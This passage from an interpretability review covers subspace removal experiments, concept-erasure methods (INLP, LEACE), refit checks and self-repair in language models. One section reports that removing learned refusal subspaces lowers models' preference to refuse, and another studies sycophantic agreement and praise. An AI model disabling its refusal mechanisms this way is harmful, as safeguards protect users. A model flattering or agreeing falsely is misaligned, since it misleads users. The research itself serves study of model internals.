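Of the four outcomes, this is the one where the behaviour survives keep-only but fails under remove-only. It is hard to attribute to fragility, because both models normally recall words perfectly, yet under keep-only they lose that ability and can still judge arguments. The remove-only result is more surprising than the keep-only result. Deleting 4,094 of 4,096 dimensions would disrupt almost any task, and the training sought a subspace that would preserve the logic task on its own. But nothing in the training required that removing the subspace would hurt logic or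 spare the other tasks.

The pattern is also limited to certain layers. In Qwen, keeping only the rank-2 subspace trained on logic is enough for the model to tell English sentences from nonsense at layer 26 and to recall words at layer 30. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspaces at layers 22 and 21 as the ones that appear specific to logic, and these layers are close to where linear probes can first detect validity. They searched many layers and ranks, so they may have picked a point where the dissociation looks unusually clean. Testing a third model at a layer chosen in advance would show how much of the dissociation remains.

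### The deduction task that both interventions hurt

One comparison task, PrOntoQA, does not fit the pattern. It tests deduction with invented categories. For example, the model might read that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, then have to decide whether Hannah is a snick. Some items require up to three such steps. Performance fell both when the researchers removed the logic subspace and when they kept only that subspace. They write that they will return to this result in their discussion, but the discussion does not mention it.

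One explanation is that longer deductions use the same machinery as the short arguments but also need something outside it, for instance to store intermediate conclusions. The task would then resemble the readout a × b, which needs both parts. This would support the claim that the subspace is about logic, since removal hurts the comparison task most like the target.

Another possibility is that the subspace carries the result of a judgement the model has already made. In Qwen, valid and invalid arguments occupy separate regions of the two-dimensional subspace, so by layer 22 the model may already have classified the argument, with later layers only passing the result on. The short arguments and PrOntoQA both require a yes-or-no judgement, with 1 for yes and 2 for no, whereas in the MMLU, word-recall and colour tasks, 1 and 2 label two listed options. A subspace that connected "yes" to 1 and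 "no" to 2 could therefore be necessary for both deduction tasks and irrelevant to the other three. Telling English sentences from nonsense also requires a yes-or-no judgement, but no deduction. If removing the subspace ruined performance on both deduction tasks but not on this one, this explanation would be much less likely.

Three of the 59 sources of factual questions are about logic, and the researchers kept those three out of all training. Separate scores for these questions would also show whether the subspace matters for logic in a different kind of question. But their MMLU score is an average over all 59 sources. Even if removal had lowered accuracy on each of the three logic sources by 30 percentage points, the average would have fallen by only 1.5 points.

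### Logic or the answer format

Most of the comparison tasks use the answers 1 and 2, as the logic task does. To test whether a subspace simply carries the ability to give those answers, Kean and Boix-Adsera also asked the same MMLU questions with the options labelled A and B. The intact Qwen model scored 0.805 with numbers and 0.799 with letters.

At the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the rank-2 logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% when the answers were labelled with numbers, but did not affect accuracy when they were labelled with letters. The model would score about 50% if it had lost its knowledge and was guessing, or about 20% if it had swapped the two labels, because it would then be right on the questions it used to get wrong. A score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped answering "1" or "2" at all. The researchers conclude that this late subspace controls the output format.

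Under the training method, this counted as a logic subspace. If the researchers had tested only logical arguments, it would have passed, because keeping it preserves accuracy and removing it destroys accuracy. It would probably also have beaten random subspaces easily, since random directions are unlikely to control two particular answer tokens. The problem showed up only when they added a comparison task with the same answers but different content, and asked the same questions in another format. In Gemma's last tested layer, removal lowered accuracy in every format, though by different amounts for numbers and letters. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may have a more abstract output mechanism that the formats share.

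Removing the layer-22 subspace in Qwen left performance on the numbered MMLU questions largely intact, so a general inability to answer 1 or 2 can't explain the result. Removal also spared multiplication, where the model writes out the product. The subspace may represent validity itself or the link between validity and a particular digit. These results can't distinguish the two, because every logical argument came with the same instruction to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. A direct test would be to ask for A or B instead and remove the same subspace without retraining it.

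Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran a test of this kind for injection. Their main dataset contains questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They learned directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and injected the same directions. Injecting the direction towards "expected" should make the model favour the letter now assigned to "expected" if the direction represents that meaning, but C if it represents the letter.

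On average over four models, the letter had more influence than the meaning. Gao and colleagues measured how far injection shifted the model's preference between two answers, in units of log-likelihood. Across the five reassignments, the shift towards the original letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, as the format effect did in Qwen. It was concentrated in a few directions to which the choice of letter is especially sensitive. The part of the injected vector along those directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

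On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the effect of injection instead followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. So a direction learned from multiple-choice answers may represent either the meaning or the letter, and researchers have to relabel the answers to find out which.

### The logic study has no random control

Kean and Boix-Adsera report no random-subspace control in their main text or four appendices. At rank 2, removing a random subspace usually does very little damage and keeping only a random subspace usually fails, so their main result would probably hold against such a control. But this is only a prediction, and low-rank random deletions did substantial damage in some of Riemenschneider and Frank's small models.

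A more demanding control would be a subspace trained in the same way for a different task, such as a rank-2 subspace trained to preserve word recall. If removing it ruined word recall but left logic intact, this would show a double dissociation between two small subspaces, rather than between two dimensions and the remaining 4,094. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose applying the method to other tasks in future work and subtracting whatever the resulting subspaces share.

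*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does report a random control for a similar pair of tests. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets of four types. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to track which brackets are still open and in what order. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace for this information and removed it from the outputs of the eight early components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they instead removed each of five random subspaces of the same rank, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%.

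The size of this effect depends on the measure. The removal reduced accuracy by about three quarters, but it reduced the model's average preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one by 63%. The two measures differ because accuracy has a threshold and counts each answer only as right or wrong.

In the keep-only test, Ji and colleagues combined several subspaces, including ones for position and for the final answer, and replaced the outputs of 24 components with their parts inside the combined subspace. This preserved 76.3% of the preference. Keeping the directions of greatest variance instead (128 for each feed-forward block and 64 for each attention head) preserved 90.3%. The keep-only result shows that the named variables carry much of what the task needs, but not that they work better than high-variance directions. The removal result has better support because it had a random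 control. It shows that the removed directions matter unusually much for brackets, but the test used only bracket strings, so it doesn't show that other abilities would survive.

### Large effects without selectivity

An intervention can beat a random baseline by a huge margin and still not be selective at all. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how models refuse five categories of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and against a platform's policy. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each request, they took the difference between the model's two internal states at the last token. They then found, for each category, the two directions along which these differences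 varied most.

They then removed one category's subspace at a time and measured how much the model's preference for answering "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed. The measure is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a change of 4 multiplies or divides the ratio of the probabilities by about 55. The average sizes of the changes over the last 12 layers were:

| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | After random removal |
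|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

The learned subspaces had 147 to 319 times as much effect as random ones, though an appendix gives the range as 24 to 319. But on average, removing one category's subspace disrupted the most affected other category at least as much as its own category.

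That comparison slightly understates how selective the subspaces are, because the largest of the effects on the four other categories will usually exceed a single effect even if removal harms all five categories equally. The average effect on the other categories is a better measure, but it leads to nearly the same conclusion. It was 91% of the effect on the same category in Llama, 94% in Gemma and 96% in Mistral. A perfectly selective removal would give 0%.

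A likely reason is that the subspaces contain the general decision to refuse or comply. Sharma and colleagues found that this decision dominates the differences between states. They filtered it out when measuring how much the categories' subspaces overlap, but they removed the unfiltered subspaces. Their results on a second dataset look like an effect on the general decision. In Gemma, removing the subspace for sexual content lowered the preference for refusing sexual requests by 4.23, and for refusing each of seven other kinds of request by 3.74 to 4.01. This resembles the answer-format confound, because all categories share the same two possible answers and a removal can affect the choice between them regardless of topic.

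Removing more directions was less selective. At one layer of Gemma, the effect on the same category was 1.75 times the average effect on the others at rank 1, 1.13 times at rank 2 and 0.82 times at rank 3. From rank 2 to rank 3, the effect on other categories rose from 3.8 to 5.1, while the effect on the same category did not increase. Removing only part of the subspace did not help either, because it reduced both effects together. Removing just the directions that two categories did not share reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

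The two studies set different standards for selectivity, so their results are not enough to conclude that logic has its own subspace and categories of refusal do not. Kean and Boix-Adsera compared logic mostly with very different tasks, such as multiplication and word recall, and removal did harm the most similar task in their set. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with other refusals. If they had compared them with multiplication instead, their subspaces might have looked highly selective too. How specific a claim of selectivity can be therefore depends on the most similar behaviour that survives the removal. The claim that a subspace is for refusing copyright requests in particular requires other refusals to survive, while the broader claim that it is for refusal requires only that unrelated abilities survive.

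### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, and compared this behaviour with nearly everything else the model does. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is tokens rather than the text's visual layout.

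Researchers averaged a model's states at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among these averages. Within those directions, the averages form a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts close together. When the researchers set the leading directions to zero at a single early layer, the model's predictions became much worse if the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They compared this effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same rank.

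A second experiment used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. Within the six dimensions, it replaced the average state for the current count with the average for another count, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This shows that the model uses the content of these directions as a character count, whereas removal shows only that line breaks depend on them.

Gurnee and colleagues caution against generally assuming that a subspace is dedicated to the features used to find it, because many other features may share the same directions. They consider removal more justified here because the model uses the character count on almost every token, which makes these directions less suitable for sharing. The small effect on other tokens could still hide damage to a rare ability. If removal destroyed an ability that matters on one token in 10,000, and raised the loss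 on that token by 5 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats. Researchers would need to test rare abilities separately to detect such damage.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours that could easily share a mechanism. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model can work out the correct answer. Genuine agreement is agreeing with a true claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is excessive flattery, such as calling the user brilliant for asking. Separating the first two is a demanding test because the model repeats what the user said in both cases.

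In one study, researchers learned a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour on each of nine datasets, then combined these into one subspace per behaviour. They removed each subspace from the model's states and checked whether the directions could still detect the behaviours. In the later layers of Qwen3-30B, detection of a behaviour fell to chance only when they removed its own subspace. In the first ten layers, removing the subspace for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, which suggests that the model represents agreement in general before it distinguishes the two kinds. Four other models showed the same pattern.

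Much of this apparent set of double dissociations follows from geometry. The detector's score is the dot product of the state with a behaviour's direction. Removing a subspace that contains that direction makes the score zero for every state, so detection falls to chance, while removing a subspace orthogonal to it changes no scores. The test therefore mostly measures the angles between the directions. The main directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The test also doesn't run the rest of the model on the edited states, so it can't show that the model would stop agreeing or flattering.

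The behavioural evidence comes from injection experiments, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the change in the target behaviour with the larger of the changes in the other two. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, injecting the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the others by at most 1.0. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where injecting praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. They also injected only the part of each direction that lies outside the other two behaviours' subspaces, and this still changed mainly the target. These results show that injection can change the three behaviours separately. To find out whether each behaviour requires a separate subspace, researchers would have to remove the subspaces while the model is answering and count how often each behaviour still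 occurs.

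## When removing has no effect because the information is still there

If removing a learned subspace leaves a model's performance unchanged, the model may still use the information that the subspace represents. Removal often deletes only the copy of the information that one particular probe was using, leaving other copies in the model's internal state.

### The same value in two coordinates

Jiang illustrates the problem with a state of two numbers, h = (y, y), where y has two possible values. If a probe uses only the first number, deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number without error.

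The effect on the model depends on which coordinate its later layers use. If they use the second, performance stays the same, and if they use the first, it collapses. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the state in both cases. The collapse shows only that the later layers need the first coordinate.

Researchers can test whether a variable survived the deletion by training a new probe on the resulting states, which is called the *refit check*. If the new probe does as well as the original, the experiment hasn't tested whether the model needs the variable, regardless of whether the model's performance changed.

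### How often the variable survives

Jiang ran the refit check on the five kinds of small model used in the bracket-task comparison. Each model has four layers and 128-dimensional states. The three tasks were parity, bracket depth and tracking the order of three objects. In the tracking task, each token stands for swapping two of the objects or rotating all three, and the model outputs which of the six possible orders they are now in. Jiang used four random seeds for each combination of model and task, for a total of 60 runs.

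Deleting the probe's direction almost never made the variable harder to read. In 58 of the 60 runs, a new probe trained after the deletion scored within 0.02 of the original. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and deleting all of them didn't remove the information either.

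On parity and rearrangement, deleting one direction cost the models between 0 and 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy, which could easily pass for evidence that they don't use these variables. (An appendix gives larger drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the effect may not be as uniformly small as that range suggests.)

Jiang then ran INLP with a limit of 100 directions. The table shows averages over four seeds. A relative drop of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to chance, which is 0.50 for parity and 0.17 for rearrangement.

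| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Rearrangement | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
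| Rearrangement | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Rearrangement | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Rearrangement | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Rearrangement | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the models lost 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The small drops from deleting a single direction therefore didn't mean that these representations were unnecessary.

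However, many of these deletions were incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one run reached the 100-direction limit before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe still scored 0.86 after the deletion, although the LSTM itself had lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy. A new probe can learn to use whatever is left in the state, whereas the LSTM's output layer keeps its old weights. Deleting 100 random directions didn't lower the LSTM's accuracy, so the result shows that the LSTM needs the deleted directions, but by the standard of the refit check it doesn't show that the LSTM needs parity.

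The results also varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.4 for both Mamba and the GRU on parity, so Jiang relies on the overall pattern rather than on any single combination.

Variables were even harder to delete from pretrained models. Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, but probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, probably because a 768-dimensional state has room for more copies of a variable. On parity, Pythia lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. The same Mamba model lost only 0.02% when Jiang deleted a single direction. New probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64 on average, so Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the effect of a complete deletion. On the bracket task, deleting random subspaces of this size did too much damage for a clear comparison.

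### A complete deletion that changed nothing

The average for the small Mamba on parity is low partly because of one unusual run. In that run, INLP needed only 23 directions, after which a new probe scored 0.514 and the model lost no accuracy. This is the only small-model run in which a complete deletion had no effect, so it is the best candidate for a variable that is readable but not needed.

That interpretation is hard to accept because the deletion came after the last of the four layers, where only a final normalisation and the output layer remain. The model had to output the parity itself, so it could have kept answering correctly only if the edited state still contained the parity or the edit failed to reach the output.

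Parity may have survived in a form that linear probes miss but normalisation exposes. For example, suppose the edited state is (1, 0) for even strings, and (1, 3) or (1, −3) equally often for odd ones. Both groups average (1, 0), so a logistic-regression probe, the kind Jiang used, learns weights of zero and performs at chance. But RMSNorm turns the even states into (1.41, 0) and the odd ones into (0.45, ±1.34), so an output layer can separate them perfectly using the first coordinate.

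A nonlinear probe trained on the edited states, or a linear one trained after the normalisation, could test this explanation. Jiang tried nonlinear probes on intact states. At the layers where the variable becomes readable, they beat linear probes by at most 0.75 percentage points, but the linear probes already scored above 99% there, so the comparison is weak evidence about what survives a deletion. The gain was larger at some earlier layers, such as 6 points at Mamba's first layer on the bracket task, which suggests that these models can store a variable partly in nonlinear form.

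### What a deletion has to remove

The best direction for reading a variable is usually not the best one for deleting it. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear probes trained with any convex loss, including logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. A linear probe can't do better on the individual states than it would if each state were replaced by its class average, so when the averages are equal, it can't distinguish the classes.

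Suppose y is 1 or −1 equally often. The first coordinate of the state is y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the second is y plus independent noise with variance 4. The best linear probe gives the coordinates weights of 4 and 1, because the first is less noisy, and is right 86.8% of the time. But the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they differ along (1, 1). Deleting the direction (4, 1) removes only part of that difference, and a new probe is still right 64.5% of the time.

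INLP removes the remaining information in later rounds. For a two-valued label, each round removes one direction, which is orthogonal to the earlier ones because they are already gone. In this example, nothing is left after the second round.

*Mean projection*, the single deletion proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, instead deletes the difference between the class averages, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. This is an ordinary remove-only intervention, and with the overall average μ as the reference point it becomes

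$$h \;\to\; h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\delta}$$

With more than two classes, the method uses one direction per class, which is the average for that class minus the average for all the others. Outliers can distort these averages, and the deletion may then be incomplete or remove the wrong thing.

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the states as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that correlate with the label, and reverses the rescaling. For a two-valued label, this simplifies to

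$$h \;\to\; h - \delta\,\frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and w is the direction that a least-squares probe would find. LEACE thus uses the probe's direction to decide how far to move each state, but moves it along the difference between the averages.

Both methods change only the amount along δ. Mean projection sets it to the average for every state, while LEACE sets it to the best linear prediction from the rest of the state. This prediction doesn't reintroduce y, because the rest of the state has the same average for both values of y. The two methods are identical when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the mean difference is optimal in this case.

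In the example, the methods compare as follows:

| Deletion | Dimensions deleted | Best new linear probe | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Mean projection | 1 | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 3.6 |

In real models INLP often needs many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to delete gender from BERT's representations of biographies. INLP can remove more than deleting hand-picked directions does. After ten rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier of gender bias scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after they deleted ten hand-picked differences such as "woman" minus "man". But later rounds find directions less connected to the label. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a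 trade-off between finding every predictive direction and finding only the meaningful ones.

Even the first round may delete the wrong feature if the label correlates with another feature the model needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) constructed a theoretical case in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* where the first round completely deletes a feature needed for the main task and leaves the target concept untouched.

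Running more rounds of INLP doesn't guarantee that the information is removed. When Cho and colleagues ran 32 rounds on the correctness of answers, probes in five models still had an AUC of 0.58–0.75. RLACE, which trains the deletion against a probe that is itself trained to recover the label, brought the AUC to about 0.5 by deleting a single direction. INLP didn't find that direction, although deleting it was enough to stop linear probes from recovering correctness.

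### Amnesic probing with smaller deletions

The choice of method can change the conclusion of an experiment. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study by Elazar and colleagues with all three methods. They deleted grammatical relations (such as subject or object), fine parts of speech and coarse parts of speech, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The intact model scored 94%. Each cell gives the accuracy after the targeted deletion, followed by the accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions:

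| Deleted property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 labels) | 9% / 5% | 79% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| Fine parts of speech (45 labels) | 15% / 5% | 65% / 94% | 71% / 94% |
| Coarse parts of speech (12 labels) | 73% / 90% | 87% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

For the first two properties, INLP deleted 779 and 765 directions from a 768-dimensional state. Many of these directions overlap, so some of the state remains. Deleting random directions did even more harm, so the INLP results are not evidence about grammar in particular. Mean projection and LEACE deleted only as many directions as there were labels. These deletions did clear damage, while random deletions of the same size had almost no effect.

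The estimated importance of coarse parts of speech also shrank. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original INLP experiment, 21 in the repetition and 4 with LEACE. LEACE still removed the property. In a refit check by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, new probes scored 34% after INLP and 26% after LEACE, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from damage to other information.

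They also tested whether restoring the property would restore performance, by giving the prediction layer the correct labels along with the edited states. Accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but to 87%, 92% and 97% after INLP. So INLP had also destroyed information that the labels couldn't replace, particularly for grammatical relations. Since 97% is higher than the intact model's score, the labels may have added more information than the deletion removed.

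Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' published numbers come from single runs on BERT. They couldn't obtain the data for phrase boundaries, the property that BERT seemed not to use in the original study, so they didn't test it. Their results show that INLP can exaggerate an effect, but not whether the original null result for phrase boundaries was correct.

The removal method can also affect which layers a property seems to matter in. Belrose and colleagues compared two methods, INLP and LEACE, for deleting 18 part-of-speech labels from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the states by 360 and still left the labels readable, while LEACE reduced it by 17. With INLP, layer 6 seemed most important. With LEACE, deletion had only mild effects before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11.

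Because LEACE does less damage, it can also be used at every layer of a language model, a procedure called *concept scrubbing*. The procedure works through the layers in order, fitting each deletion to states that the earlier deletions have already changed. Deletions fitted separately to the intact model might miss information, since editing one layer changes the states in all later ones. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69.

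In Pythia-6.9B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. That is worse than the 2.66 expected from a model that ignores context and predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Random deletions raised the loss only to 0.66, but the damage from scrubbing is still too large to attribute easily to parts of speech alone.

### How complete and how selective deletions are

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that amnesic probing assumes the deletion is precise. If the deletion leaves some of the property behind or damages other properties, researchers can't tell what a change in behaviour means. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They call a deletion *complete* if it fully removes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone, and they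 score completeness and selectivity from 0 to 1.

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural. In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and RLACE scored 0.30, and both scored 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it moves the state to the opposite side of each probe's boundary instead of deleting the property, so that a singular subject looks plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

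These scores come from separate *validation probes*, which Canby and colleagues trained on unedited states and applied to edited states without further training. They argue that interpretability work should test whether the model already uses the remaining information. A refitted probe instead tests whether something could learn to use it, which the model's later layers can't do because their weights are fixed.

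This is a reasonable objection when removal causes a drop. In the LSTM trained on parity, for example, a new probe could still read most of the variable, but the output layer couldn't. When removal has no effect, the refit check is the more useful of the two, since a validation probe may fail only because the one copy it relied on is gone, while later layers still use another.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the low completeness scores may also partly reflect how the validation probes behave on unfamiliar states. Every real subject is either singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on a state with that property missing.

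More recent studies show several other ways for information to survive:

- **Shrinking a direction doesn't delete it.** *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a soft filter that reduces the amounts along some directions without setting them to zero. New probes averaged 0.893 balanced accuracy both before and after, because a probe can undo the shrinkage with larger weights.
- **A probe can't delete what it can't read.** *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE to delete text from models that process speech. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could read character sequences aligned with the audio, so deleting what it found was effective. In a model called Ultravox, the text wasn't stored in that format, and the same kind of probe missed it. A deletion based on that probe would have produced a misleading null result.
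- **A variable may be unreadable overall but readable within groups.** Suppose that along some direction the average is 1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, and the reverse for surgeons. With equal numbers in each group, the overall averages for men and women match, so LEACE deletes nothing, yet a model that knows the profession could work out the gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes these two standards of deletion.

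No general solution exists for nonlinear copies. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says the usual choice is between linear methods, which have proofs but are incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which delete more in practice but have offered few guarantees. It proposes a nonlinear method whose guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Nonlinear deletion can also remove more of the state. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), concepts became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that deleting a variable against every possible nonlinear probe is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, because a state could in principle hold the variable in encrypted form.

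A deletion that passes the refit check can support a more precise conclusion. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to delete a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent from an early layer. A new probe's R², the share of the variation it can predict, fell from 0.903 to about 0. The model's final states still predicted redshift, a measure related to a galaxy's distance, with an R² of 0.865, compared with 0.918 in the intact model and 0.908 after a control deletion. Most of the readable redshift information therefore didn't depend on spatial extent being linearly available at that layer.

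### Checks for a null result

Before concluding that a model doesn't need a variable, researchers should make four checks, in this order:

1. **Refit the probe.** Train a new probe on the edited states, using separate data to test it. If it beats chance, the null result is uninterpretable. If it doesn't, try a nonlinear probe, and repeat the check within groups of inputs that the model is likely to treat differently.
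2. **Measure the energy.** A single direction should pass Jiang's threshold of three times the variance of a random one.
3. **Check the rank.** Making the averages of 11 classes equal can take 10 directions, so deleting one is rarely enough for such a label. For INLP, report whether the search stopped because probes failed or because it reached a limit, and delete random subspaces of the same rank for comparison.
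4. **Confirm that the probe and the edit use the same tensor.** Read the state back from the running model after the edit, check that the amounts along the deleted directions equal the reference values, and use these states for the refit check. If researchers instead apply the deletion to saved copies of the states, a new probe can fail on those copies while the running model still has the variable.

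## When removing has no effect because the model has another route

A deletion can pass every check for leftover information and still not change the model's behaviour. Suppose researchers delete a variable at layer 10, and no new probe can read it from the edited states. Later layers might still produce the right answer, because another part of the network supplies it or because they work out the variable again from the rest of the prompt. Researchers call it *self-repair* when later components compensate for a deletion.

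### Parallel copies, backups and rewriting

A model may have a *parallel copy*, a second component that supplies the same answer whether or not the first is deleted. Either one is enough, as in the toy readout min(1, a + b). A *backup* contributes little in the intact model and more after the deletion. A later layer may also write the deleted component back into the residual stream along the same directions, so the deletion lasts only a few layers.

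An ordinary remove-only test gives the same result in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers can measure later components, delete more, or *freeze* a component, which means holding its output at its value from the unedited run on the same prompt. In idealised cases, they would find:

| Test | Parallel copy | Backup | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure later components after the deletion | The copy's output stays the same | The backup's output grows | The deleted amount returns in later states |
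| Delete both components | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Delete the subspace at every later layer | Behaviour survives if the copy uses other directions | Behaviour survives if the backup uses other directions | Behaviour fails |
| Delete the first component and freeze the second | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Deleting two components usually does more damage than deleting one, so a large effect from deleting both suggests redundancy only if it exceeds the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

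Freezing all later components at their original outputs would hide most of the damage from an early deletion. The model computed those outputs from the intact state, so they already include whatever the deleted component contributed to them. Researchers should therefore freeze only the components they suspect of compensating.

Deleting directions at every layer prevents the model from writing back along them, but it may still use other routes. When Jalal-Kamali deleted a direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, 14 of the 44 clarifying questions remained. These could come from a separate mechanism or from an imprecise estimate of the direction. The directions learned from the two halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so deleting one would leave about a third of the other's squared length.

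### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. They suggested that the heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could teach it to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

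They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention part at the last token with its output from other prompts. They compared two measures of the layer's importance for the model's top answer. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the answer's score with all other outputs held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the score changes when later layers can respond to the replacement.

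On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a deletion can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues deleted the attention output of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than it had in the intact model. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

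Late feed-forward parts also compensated, by lowering the top answer's score less than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The Hydra effect was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the deleted attention output explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from feed-forward parts suppressing the answer less, and hardly any came from new heads.

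Rushing and Nanda deleted single attention heads and looked for self-repair, using ordinary text from the models' training data instead of one kind of prompt. They defined self-repair as the difference between the head's direct effect on the output and the drop in the output when the head is deleted. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

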